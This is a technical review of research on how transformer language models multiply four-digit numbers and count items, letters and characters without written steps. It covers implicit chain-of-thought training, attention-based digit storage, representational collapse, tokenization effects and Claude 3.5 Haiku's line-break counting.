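By 2026, some models could multiply four-digit numbers without written steps and with almost no errors. Baherwani and colleagues published the following baselines in July 2026. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and each model answered the same 1,000 problems with reasoning switched off. The right-hand column gives accuracy on expressions with five to seven nested operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) \* 2, where % gives the remainder.

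| Model | Four-digit products | Nested operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 31.5% |
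| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 12.4% |

The scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are less certain than the others and may be too high, because their interfaces did not let the researchers begin the reply with "Answer:".

Qwen3.5-397B does well on products and badly on nested expressions, as a model with plenty of width and little usable depth would. A four-digit product contains far more one-digit operations than a nested expression, but most of them can run in parallel, whereas many operations in a nested expression have to wait for the result of another. The nested expressions also include negative numbers, whole-number division and remainders, which may be rarer in training, so depth may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.5 does well on both, provided that its answers were direct.

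Qwen3.5-397B's score also varied a good deal with the setup. It got 99.3% through a commercial service, but when Baherwani and colleagues ran the model themselves on the same kind of problem, it got 90.6% with ten examples and 0% with none. The examples show the model what form the answer should take. They add no layers and are unlikely to teach it to multiply, so the 0% probably reflects a failure to give a bare number in the expected form. A low score for direct answers can therefore understate what the layers can compute. A high score is easier to interpret because it shows that the model had enough layers to compute the answers in the passes it used.

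There is less evidence for longer factors. Baherwani and colleagues report that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit products without reasoning, but they think models cannot solve five-digit products this way. This appears to conflict with sanand0's informal test, in which three models got perfect scores with factors of up to nine digits.

But sanand0 does not state the reasoning settings, and says that some models in the test wrote out their working. One of them, o3-mini, replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766 to simplify a product. So we can't tell whether the perfect scores came from direct answers. The comparison with 2025, when no model solved the nine-digit problem, is also imperfect because JavaScript had rounded the answer sanand0 checked against.

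The improvement on four-digit products is much better supported. GPT-4 got 4% of them right without written steps, while GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. Greater depth probably does not explain the improvement, since Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4. If that is true of GPT-5.5, the difference must come mainly from training, width or how the model represents numbers.

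A smaller experiment separates the effect of training from that of depth more directly. *Seq-VCR* fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to multiply four-digit numbers, and the model got 25% right. Adding a training method meant to keep the intermediate layers' representations from collapsing raised accuracy to 52%, with the same 12 layers and no extra tokens.

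## A two-layer transformer that learns four-digit multiplication

*Seq-VCR* doubled GPT-2 Small's accuracy on four-digit multiplication without adding a layer. The two-layer model that UChicago News described, from a September 2025 study, shows a much wider gap between what a network's layers can compute and what they learn to compute through ordinary training.

Its researchers trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer, starting from random weights. The 80,800 training problems each multiply two four-digit numbers, and every number runs from its lowest digit to its highest. The problem 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 therefore becomes 1338 × 5105, with the answer 56997714. Accuracy depended on the training method and not on the number of layers:

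| Training method | Layers | Whole products right |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | 2 | about 1% |
| Problems and answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written working, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Problems, answers and a target for running sums | 2 | 99% |

Trained on only problems and answers, the two-layer model got about 81% of individual digits right after 13 passes through the training data and did no better after 60. If each digit had an independent 81% chance of being right, about 19% of the eight-digit answers would be entirely correct. In fact 1% were, which suggests that the mistakes are concentrated in a few digits that the model almost never gets right together.

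### Deleting the working one token at a time

The method that reached 100% is implicit chain of thought (ICoT). The model first learns to write out its working. The researchers then delete the working a little at a time and keep training, until the model gives only the answer. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* had earlier trained a model to reproduce the hidden activations of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. GPT-2 Small trained this way got 97% of four-digit products right but only 10% of five-digit ones.

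Deng and colleagues introduced the gradual version in 2024. For 12 × 34, the working consists of the rows 48 and 360. With the digits reversed, the problem is 2 1 × 4 3 and training goes through these stages:

| Stage | Working the model has to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
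| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At each stage, the model has to move only a small part of the calculation from written tokens into its activations. The steps still written out provide training targets for the later part of the calculation. By stage 6, the model has the same input and output as one trained only on problems and answers, but it started the stage with weights that could already multiply.

The schedule deletes one token at a time, but gets through several in each pass through the training data. If a pass takes T steps and the schedule removes Δ tokens per pass, the number of tokens missing after t steps is

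s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Deng and colleagues used Δ = 8 for multiplication, so the 46 tokens of working for four-digit factors disappear within 6 passes and the 246 tokens for nine-digit factors within 31. The two-layer model also lost 8 tokens per pass. Its working was longer because it included running totals as well as rows, and training converged after 13 passes.

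This training is fragile. When Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass on seven-digit factors, the model failed to converge. Deleting the working from the end instead of the beginning gave much worse results. They suspect this is because the model can spread the work of early tokens across all the positions of the problem, whereas the last tokens depend on earlier ones, so their work must fit into only a few positions. To make the transitions less abrupt, they reset the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) after each deletion and, about 2% of the time, deleted extra tokens ahead of schedule.

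Even then, one run on nine-digit factors solved the task without written working, while another that differed only in its random seed failed. Both models had 12 layers, so the failed run does not show that 12 layers are too few.

### Storing pairs of digits and retrieving them

The UChicago study then examined how the two-layer ICoT model multiplies. By the column formula, the hundreds digit of the answer, c₂, depends on three partial products in its own column (a₀b₂, a₁b₁ and a₂b₀) and three in the lower columns (a₀b₁, a₁b₀ and a₀b₀), which determine the carry.

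For 8331 × 5015, the three products in the hundreds column are 1 × 0, 3 × 1 and 3 × 5, which add up to 18. The tens column sums to 16 and carries 1, so the hundreds total is 19 and c₂ is 9.

In the first layer, attention heads collect pairs of digits, one from each factor, and store them at positions earlier in the text. In the second layer, at the position where the model predicts c₂, heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed to compute c₂. A diagram of these connections looks like a tree, with c₂ at the top, the storage positions below it and the original digits at the bottom.

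The model can attend only to the current and earlier positions, so it can store a pair only after it has read both digits. It can store the 3 and 5 of a₂b₀ as soon as it reaches the 5, which is the first digit of the second factor, but it must read two more digits before it can store a₀b₂. It can also store pairs at the later digits, the marks between problem and answer, and the answer digits already written. Storing many pairs requires width but little depth.

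The model can store a pair of digits without multiplying them. An attention head adds the vectors of the two digits. Each digit has 10 possible vectors, so there are up to 100 different sums, and the set of these sums is called a Minkowski sum. If the sums stay distinct, a later part of the network can look up the product for each one. The digit vectors follow a periodic code, or Fourier features, with periods of 10, 5 and 2.

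Six periodic terms (counting a constant) explain about 84% of the variation in the input vectors and 99% in the last hidden layer. Six such terms would explain about 56% of the variation among ten random values on average, so the last-layer result is the stronger evidence. The ordinarily trained model lacks both this digit code and this way of combining digits.

The digits already written also simplify the carry. In 8331 × 5015, the two lowest columns contribute 5 + 160 = 165. The model has already written the 5 and the 6, which account for 65, so exactly 100 is left over, a carry of 1 into the hundreds. In general, the total in column k, including the carry, is

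ĉₖ = sₖ + (sₖ₋₁ − cₖ₋₁)/10 + (sₖ₋₂ − cₖ₋₂)/100 + …,

where sₖ is the sum of the partial products in column k and cₖ is the answer's digit there. This is a single weighted sum. Given the stored products and the earlier digits, a network doesn't need to work through the carries one by one. The trained model may do it differently, but the formula helps explain how two layers can be enough.

### Why the middle digits stall

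With ordinary training, the model learns the outer digits first and then makes no progress on the middle ones. The units digit depends on one partial product, while the column for c₃ contains four and also receives a carry from three lower columns. In the 12-layer model, training never produced the signal needed to learn the middle digits, and their errors did not decline. The researchers describe this as a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer improve the predictions even though a very different set of weights would solve the task.

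A likely reason is that learning part of a middle column hardly improves the predicted digit. Suppose that a model knows the carry into a column with four partial products, but only some of the products. For random digits, the best possible accuracy on the answer's digit is as follows:

| Products known | Best accuracy on the digit | Reduction in squared error on the column total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0% |
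| 1 | 12% | 25% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

A model trained only to predict digits gains almost nothing from learning the first or second product. If it had to predict the column total instead, each product it learned would reduce its error by the same amount.

The researchers added a training target of this kind. They attached an extra output to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained both outputs to predict the column total with its carry. For 8331 × 5015, the eight targets are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4, and their last digits are the answer's digits in order. Training then minimised

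L = L(next token) + λ · mean of (z − ĉ)²,

where z is the prediction from one of the extra outputs, ĉ is the true total, λ sets the weight of the new target, and the mean covers both heads and all eight digits. The two-layer model reached 99% without seeing any written working. It learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ early, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅.

The resulting model also collects pairs of digits in its first layer, but one head in its second layer attends directly to all the digits needed to compute a column. Two-layer models can therefore multiply in more than one way. The researchers acknowledge that their extra target is specific to multiplication. Writing down the running totals requires already knowing the algorithm.

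### Expressible but hard to learn

A task is expressible by a network if some setting of the weights performs it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. The same two-layer architecture solved 1%, 99% or 100% of the problems depending on how the researchers trained it, so four-digit multiplication was expressible in every case and the 1% result was a failure of learning. The 12-layer model's failure must also be a failure of learning, because its additional layers could pass along what the first two computed.

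*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes a similar gap. Addition and multiplication are both in TC0, so shallow circuits can compute them, but transformers learn addition much better. The paper points to average sensitivity, a measure of how many input digits would change an output digit if altered one at a time. For addition, it grows very slowly as the summands get longer. In 4321 + 1234, changing the units digits usually leaves the thousands digit as it is. In a product, changing almost any lower digit of either factor can alter a middle digit.

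The UChicago study also remarks that a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters plateaus at 95% on this task. That figure belongs to MathGLM-2B, which was not a fine-tuned model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, trained it from scratch on 50 million arithmetic records, starting with numbers of up to 5 digits and later adding 50,000 records with numbers of up to 12. Combining their description of the models with Deng and colleagues' accuracy figures gives:

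| Model | Layers | Length of vectors | Four-digit products right | Five-digit products right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathGLM-100M | 35 | 512 | 80% | 56% |
| MathGLM-500M | 40 | 1,024 | 90% | 60% |
| MathGLM-2B | 40 | 2,048 | 95% | 90% |

The 95% is one model's score, and the upward trend shows no sign of leveling off there. The two largest models have the same number of layers, so depth cannot explain the rise from 60% to 90% on five-digit factors. The 2B model's vectors are twice as long, and it trained for 155,000 steps instead of 135,000.

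### What two layers did not have to do

The two-layer model generates each answer in eight passes, lowest digit first, and each pass can use the digits already generated. The result therefore does not show that two layers could generate the digits in the usual order, highest first, let alone compute a complete product in one pass.

The result also covers only four-digit factors. Longer factors need more storage positions and larger totals, and weights suited to eight-digit answers may not work for other lengths. Finally, the network learns no other task, whereas a language model has to use the same layers for every subject in its training text, so it may never develop such a specialised mechanism even if it has plenty of layers.

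A later experiment avoids the first of these limits. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to write four-digit products starting from the highest digit, without writing out intermediate steps. They used a million problems, padded shorter numbers with zeros, and included more problems with many carries than a random sample would. Three runs with spaces between all the digits reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while a single run without spaces reached 1%.

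Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because they give each prediction its own position. Without spaces, the vector at one digit has to represent that digit and also predict the next one. The spaced models predict each digit from the space just before it, and the activations there form a ring, with the angle corresponding to the incoming carry, which can be as high as 30 in their data.

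They tested whether the model uses this information by patching. They took pairs of problems whose carries into the thousands digit were 5 and 10, and whose column sums for that digit were nearly always the same, and copied the vector at the space before the digit from one problem to the other. The digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 46% of cases when they patched after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Because the column sums matched, the vector could hold either the carry or the column's total including the carry. Either way, the model builds up an explicit intermediate result over several layers, which is more like a method than the separate rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues describe in Llama.

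The remaining mistakes are mostly in the two middle digits and almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause such a mistake, and so would a small error in the angle that represents the digit.

### Longer factors in the same 12 layers

Deng and colleagues used ICoT to train GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, on much longer factors than the two-layer model could handle. Another group got even further without ICoT. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a network of the same size from random weights, using only problems and answers. The table compares the two methods with ordinary training:

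| Digits in each factor | Ordinary training (Deng and colleagues) | ICoT | Shen and colleagues' format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 11 | 0% | not fully internalised | 100% |
| 15 | not tested | not tested | 84% |

For nine-digit factors, ICoT replaced 246 tokens of written working with computation inside 12 layers. Deng and colleagues point out that 12 is far below the number of written steps. The model must therefore have done many of those steps in parallel, although it could spread some of the work over the answer's 19 tokens.

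With eleven-digit factors, the ICoT model got more than 70% right at four times the speed of full written working, but it still had to write some of the steps. Deng and colleagues attribute this to limited model capacity. A lack of layers is an unlikely reason, because adding either 9 or 11 partial products in pairs takes four rounds. Shen and colleagues also got essentially perfect results on eleven-digit factors with 12 layers. Training may have been the obstacle for ICoT, since longer factors require more written working to delete, and each deletion can disrupt training.

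Shen and colleagues succeeded by changing the data. They put a space before each digit, mixed short and long factors, padded the short ones with zeros and wrote the product backwards. In a version with factors of up to five digits, accuracy on four-digit products was 8% with neither padding nor reversal, 28% with reversal alone, 73% with padding alone and 100% with both. Padding turns a short problem into a long one with many zeros, so what the model learns from easy problems also applies to hard ones.

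These results limit what the two-layer study shows about ordinary training. That study also reversed the digits, and its numbers all had the same length, but its training set contained no short factors. Shen and colleagues succeeded without written working or an extra target, which suggests that easy examples can let a model learn gradually when four-digit problems alone do not. They also trained on 300,000 problems for 300 passes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the short factors. When they used factors of up to 20 digits, results on the longest ones were poor, though they had not tuned the training.

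ICoT works less well on word problems. When Mistral 7B answered GSM8K problems without written steps, ICoT raised its accuracy from 38% to 51%, but it scored 68% when it wrote out its reasoning. These problems mix language with arithmetic, so the remaining gap could come from difficulty in learning, limited capacity or too few serial steps.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses ICoT theoretically on parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of a certain symbol. The written steps combine the symbols in pairs, round by round. Training replaces one round at a time with padding tokens, and one layer learns to compute each round. A list of 1,024 symbols would need 1,023 written steps but only ten layers. The proof relies on this pairwise structure, so it gives no reason to expect that ICoT could compress steps that must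 happen one after another.

### Is the distance between digits to blame?

The UChicago study attributes the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies, because a middle digit of the answer depends on digits spread across both factors. Wei (2026) disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependencies come from writing the problem as a single line of digits and processing it with a transformer, and disappear in a better arrangement.

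Wei places the partial products of two binary numbers on a grid, with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, every value moves one cell diagonally towards the edge, where products with the same place value add up and carries pass from one cell to the next. Each step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. Applying it repeatedly, the network got every test product right at all the lengths Wei tried, up to 4,096 binary digits, with 50 pairs tested at each of the longer lengths.

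The network generalises remarkably well to longer numbers, but this is weak evidence about why transformers fail. The grid already contains every partial product in its proper place, so the network does not have to find and combine the right pairs of digits, which is mainly what the attention tree does. It is also trained on the correct next state of the grid, not just the final answer. Wei tested only binary numbers, for which each partial product is 0 or 1, and he accepts that decimal numbers may need a more elaborate encoding.

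The grid also uses many steps in place of long-distance connections. Multiplying two 4,096-bit numbers took 4,106 steps, each depending on the one before. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot run that many steps in one pass. Wei does not count information that travels from cell to cell as a long-range dependency, so part of the dispute is about terminology. The highest digits of the product still depend on digits throughout both numbers.

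Wei's comparison also makes it hard to blame the layout alone. He trained five other designs, three of them transformers, on the same grid in the same way. All five learned to predict a single step perfectly, but when they had to repeat the step on numbers longer than those in training, their accuracy fell to 0%. Wei argues that layout and architecture form one unit that no experiment can separate. If so, his experiment shows that one combination works very well, but not that the layout makes the others fail.

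The two-layer study is a more direct test. Adding a training target for running sums raised accuracy from 1% to 99% without changing the architecture or the layout of the digits in a line. The layout therefore did not prevent two layers from multiplying, though it may well have made the method harder to learn.

Wei has a stronger case that distance itself is not the obstacle. The spaces in Satariyan and colleagues' problems put the digits about twice as far apart, yet accuracy rose from 1% to 89%. Shen and colleagues' model also multiplied eleven-digit factors, whose digits are much further apart than those of four-digit factors. The number of digits a model has to combine before its predictions improve explains the stalled middle digits better than the distance between the combined digits does.

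Satariyan and colleagues propose training models with spaces only in the problem or only in the answer. If spaces in the answer were enough, that would support their idea that each prediction needs its own position. If spaces in the problem were also necessary, the alignment of the digits would probably matter too. They also propose repeating the compact format with several random seeds, since the 1% in their comparison comes from a single run.

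## Counting items, letters and characters

Models that answer directly can miscount ten or twenty items, even though counting involves no partial products or carries and the answer is often a single token.

### Adding one at a time or averaging

To count the a's in the list a a b b a c c d a, a person would go through it from left to right and add one at each a, reaching 4. A model that kept a running total this way would run out of layers on a long list.

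Attention allows another way to count that takes almost no serial steps. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads at each position, with weights that always add up to 1. Suppose a list of nine letters contains four a's, and the head gives every position the same weight. If it reads a 1 at each a and a 0 at every other letter, its output is 4/9, or about 0.44. Multiplying that by the length of the list gives 4. The same two operations, averaging and multiplying, would work for a list of 900 letters.

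An average gives the share of matching items in a list, not their number. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 and 1100, which contain different numbers of ones, although half the digits in each are ones. To count the ones, the network therefore also needs the length of the list, which it can get from information about positions. In a list of only a's, the share is 1 at any length, so the whole count has to come from information about positions.

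Turning the share into a count also takes more precision as the list grows. One more "a" changes the share by 0.11 in a list of nine letters but by only 0.001 in a list of a thousand. In the bfloat16 format, 400/1000 and 401/1000 both round to about 0.4004, so the network would have to learn to represent the share with several numbers.

### Vector length and vocabulary size

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues worked out how large a transformer must be to count in parallel. In their main task, the model must report how many times the last token of a sequence appears in that sequence. They describe two solutions, each with one layer and one attention head.

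The first is a histogram, which gives each token in the vocabulary its own coordinate, so a is (1, 0, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0, 0). Averaging the vectors of the nine-letter list gives (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), the share of each letter. An MLP then picks out the coordinate for the letter in question and scales it up to a count. The vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

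With a larger vocabulary, some tokens' vectors must overlap, so each of those tokens adds a little to another's count. If the vocabulary is at least twice the vector length d, at least one pair of unit-length vectors has a dot product of 1/√(2d − 1) or more in absolute value. For d = 64, this is 0.089, so in a list with 50 copies of each token in such a pair, each token's count is off by about 4.4.

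The second solution, CountAttend, works even when the vocabulary is much larger than d. The last token gives nearly all its attention to copies of itself. If there are four copies, each gets a weight of about 1/4. A marker at the last position lets the network read this weight, and an MLP turns 1/4 into 4.

Here the difficulty is the final conversion. The MLP has to output 100 when the weight is 0.0100 and 101 when it is 0.0099. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the number of neurons this takes grows in proportion to the length of the list. The attention also has to become sharper, so that many small weights on other tokens don't add up. If matching tokens score T and the largest overlap between two different tokens' vectors is J, the construction needs

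T ≥ ln(2n) / (1 − J)

for a list of n tokens. For a thousand tokens, T must be at least 7.6 without any overlap and 15.2 with an overlap of 0.5. Both solutions therefore fail on large problems because of width or precision, while their depth stays at one layer.

Depth does matter for a harder task, reporting the count of the most frequent token. If the first half of a list contains the members of one set and the second half those of another, a token occurs twice only if the sets share a member. To detect a shared member, a single attention layer has to pass on a lot of information about the first half. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the layer's vector length times the number of heads times the bits per number must grow with the length of the list or the size of the vocabulary, whichever is smaller. The proof doesn't extend to two layers, where the first can count every token and the second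 can pick the largest count.

For deeper transformers, they prove that on some list of N + 1 tokens, the counting error is at least

N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)ᴸ · R / (m^(1/d) − 1),

where m is the vocabulary size, L the number of layers, H the number of heads, R the largest length of an input vector, and K₁ and K₂ limits on how much the attention and MLP weights can amplify a difference. This says little about large models. With 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003. The subtracted term is then more than 300 times R, even if the layers amplify nothing, and the guaranteed error disappears for all but very long lists. (The paper's commentary has a larger vocabulary pushing m^(1/d) towards 1, but longer vectors do that.)

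The experiments fit the width account better at small scale. The researchers trained small transformers with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers on lists of 50 to 200 tokens. The error rose steadily with vocabulary size until it matched that of guessing the average count, and it rose more slowly with longer vectors. More layers and heads also reduced the error, but it still rose with vocabulary size. Training lasted only 3,000 steps, so some of these models may have been large enough to count accurately but not trained for long enough to learn how.

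Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pre-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of 5 to 30 numbers, and told them to reply with just one number. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B got much worse as the lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini made much smaller errors. The lists contained at most eight different numbers, far fewer than the number of dimensions in any of these models' vectors, so the width limit can't explain the failures. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's and Phi's training on code, mathematics and synthetic data. They interpret the remaining decline as a sign of an architectural limit, but ten lists per setting is weak evidence for that.

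Gemma 2 2B still made counting errors when it wrote out its steps. On one list of 20 numbers, it went through the items one by one and counted a 2 that wasn't in the list. On longer lists, it often wrote a short Python program and then made up the program's output.

### Long lists that become indistinguishable

Barbero and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5, then Google's leading model, on four tasks: adding 1 + 1 + … + 1, counting the ones in a string of only ones, doing the same in a string where about 70% of the digits are ones, and counting how many times a word appears in a sentence. Errors grew rapidly as the inputs got longer. When the sum had about a hundred or more terms, Gemini often answered 100. The researchers compare this to subitising, the way people recognise a small quantity at a glance.

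One proposed explanation for the decline is representational collapse. A string of n ones and a string of n + 1 ones produce nearly the same average, so the model's final vectors for the two strings move closer together as n grows. Once the vectors round to the same numbers, the model must give both strings the same answer, so at least one answer is wrong. In the smaller model Gemma 7B, the difference came close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits, and later when the digits varied.

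Adding more layers could not restore a difference that rounding had removed. Changing the input can help. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always hold for the positional encoding used in many current models. Collapse also doesn't explain why Gemini answered 100 rather than some other number. A model that represents the quantity only roughly and defaults to common round numbers would behave this way.

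### Letters hidden inside tokens

To count the letters in a word, a model must also know which letters each token contains. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model has to know that these tokens contain one, zero and two r's. Adding 1 + 0 + 2 is then trivial. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, point out that models of GPT-4's size should have enough layers to count to ten.

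They measured the effect of tokenization by giving GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's. In one format, the tokenizer merged neighbouring letters. In another, quotation marks and commas made every letter a separate token. The table shows how often the model counted the a's correctly, with 1,000 strings for each range of lengths:

| Letters in the string | Merged letters, direct answer | Merged letters, written steps | Separate letters, direct answer | Separate letters, written steps |
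|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 | 15.1% | 9.1% | 15.8% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Giving each letter its own token improved direct answers on short strings but hardly at all on long ones. Lack of access to individual letters is therefore only part of the problem, even for a string about as long as "strawberry". Tokenization mattered far more when the model wrote out its steps. When letters were merged into larger tokens, writing out the steps lowered accuracy on the longer strings. Every wrong count in the researchers' analysis of strings of 30 to 40 letters was too low, which would happen if the model overlooked letters inside a token.

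Zhang and colleagues blame the poor direct answers on limited depth, because a transformer can add one only as many times as its layers allow. That limit applies to counting one at a time but not to counting in parallel, which keeps the task within TC0. The gain from written steps doesn't show that depth is the cause, because writing gives the model more passes and also replaces a share it must estimate precisely with an exact running total. It would help whether the problem was depth or imprecise estimation.

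In strings of 20 to 30 separate letters, direct answers were right 30.2% of the time for the b's but only 15.8% for the a's. A shortage of steps does not explain this gap well, because the strings and the layers were the same. The researchers suspect that attention picks out rarer letters more easily. But in a similar test, direct answers were no more accurate for z, the rarer letter (30.6%), than for e (32.5%).

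### How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows where to break a line

Language models handle another kind of character counting well. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings, a model has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so Claude starts a new line.

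Claude receives text as tokens, without character counts. To predict where a line will break, it has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths since the last line break, compare the total with the line width, and check whether the next word fits. In tests on ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude gave the correct line breaks a high probability by the third line at every width.

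Several attention heads work in parallel to count the characters in the current line. Near the start of a line, each head attends to the previous line break. After a number of tokens that differs from head to head, it spreads its attention over the recent tokens instead. Tokens average about four characters, so this shift indicates roughly how many characters have gone by, and the head corrects the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Claude can therefore estimate positions up to 150 characters into the line well within two layers, without adding the characters one by one.

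Claude also stores the count in few dimensions, along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in its average vectors for different counts. Giving each of the 150 possible counts its own direction, as in the histogram, would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would need only one, but the points would either lie too close together or stretch over too large a range. Even on the curve, neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart, and probes trained to read the exact count after the second layer have a typical error of 5 characters.

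Claude compares the count with the line width using attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads. At each line break, the model represents the width of that line on a curve similar to the one for the count. A boundary head rotates one curve relative to the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. As a result, the head attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head produces similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, but other heads respond most strongly at different distances, and their combined output separates these cases. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

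Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. When they removed the six dimensions that represent the character count, Claude's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts. This changed whether Claude broke the line, even when they made the replacement only within the six dimensions.

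The researchers also found that the string "@@" could disrupt the model's counting, somewhat like an optical illusion. In records of changes to code, "@@" can mark a place to start counting from. When they inserted it into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model became worse at predicting new lines. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

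This success shows that a few layers are enough for a useful count, but an error of 5 characters would make an answer about the letters in a word wrong. Predicting line breaks tolerates more error, because a rough count is good enough until the line is nearly full. Claude's training data also included many wrapped texts. Such training may matter more than model size, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-break test on open models and finds that size alone does not determine how well they do.

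### Lists of whole words in recent tests

Counting whole words in a list avoids the problem of hidden letters. In September 2026, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, published results for seven open models on lists of 3 to 15 items. The prompt told the models to return only one integer. One of the seven reasons before it answers. The other six scored as follows:

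| Model | Common words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% |

Random strings were easier for every model to count than common words, although each string took about four times as many tokens. Splitting items into more tokens therefore doesn't always make counting harder. The random strings were more distinctive, which may have helped the models tell them apart.

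The errors of Qwen 2.5 32B are hard to explain by a lack of layers. The model correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven. Across all kinds of list, its accuracy was 40 percentage points higher on lengths of 10, 12 and 14 than on 11, 13 and 15. If the model had too few layers to count eleven items, it should not do better on twelve. In one test with eleven items, after writing 1 as the first digit, it gave 2 a probability of about 89% as the second digit and the correct digit 11%. Gemma 2 27B also favoured even numbers, while Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low.

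When the models were wrong, linear probes on the last layer still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the models usually represent the count but fail to turn it into the right token. That may be too strong a conclusion, because many common words are single tokens and the probes could be detecting the position where the list ends, which the models would still have to convert into a count.

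They also tried to correct the errors by reversing and halving the output of a late MLP. This fixed about 20% of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen 2.5 32B but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, after a correction for how they chose the layer. The same mistake can therefore have different causes in different models. When they applied the change to all lists, it fixed 84 of Qwen's answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

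Newer models appear to count short lists better. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports scores of 78%, 96% and 100% for Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on sequences of up to 20 items. These scores reflect direct answers only if reasoning was switched off. The wording of the question also matters. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), eleven models averaged below 20% on sentences of ten words or Chinese characters, but the question was how many "tokens" the sentence contained, and a word can be more than one token.

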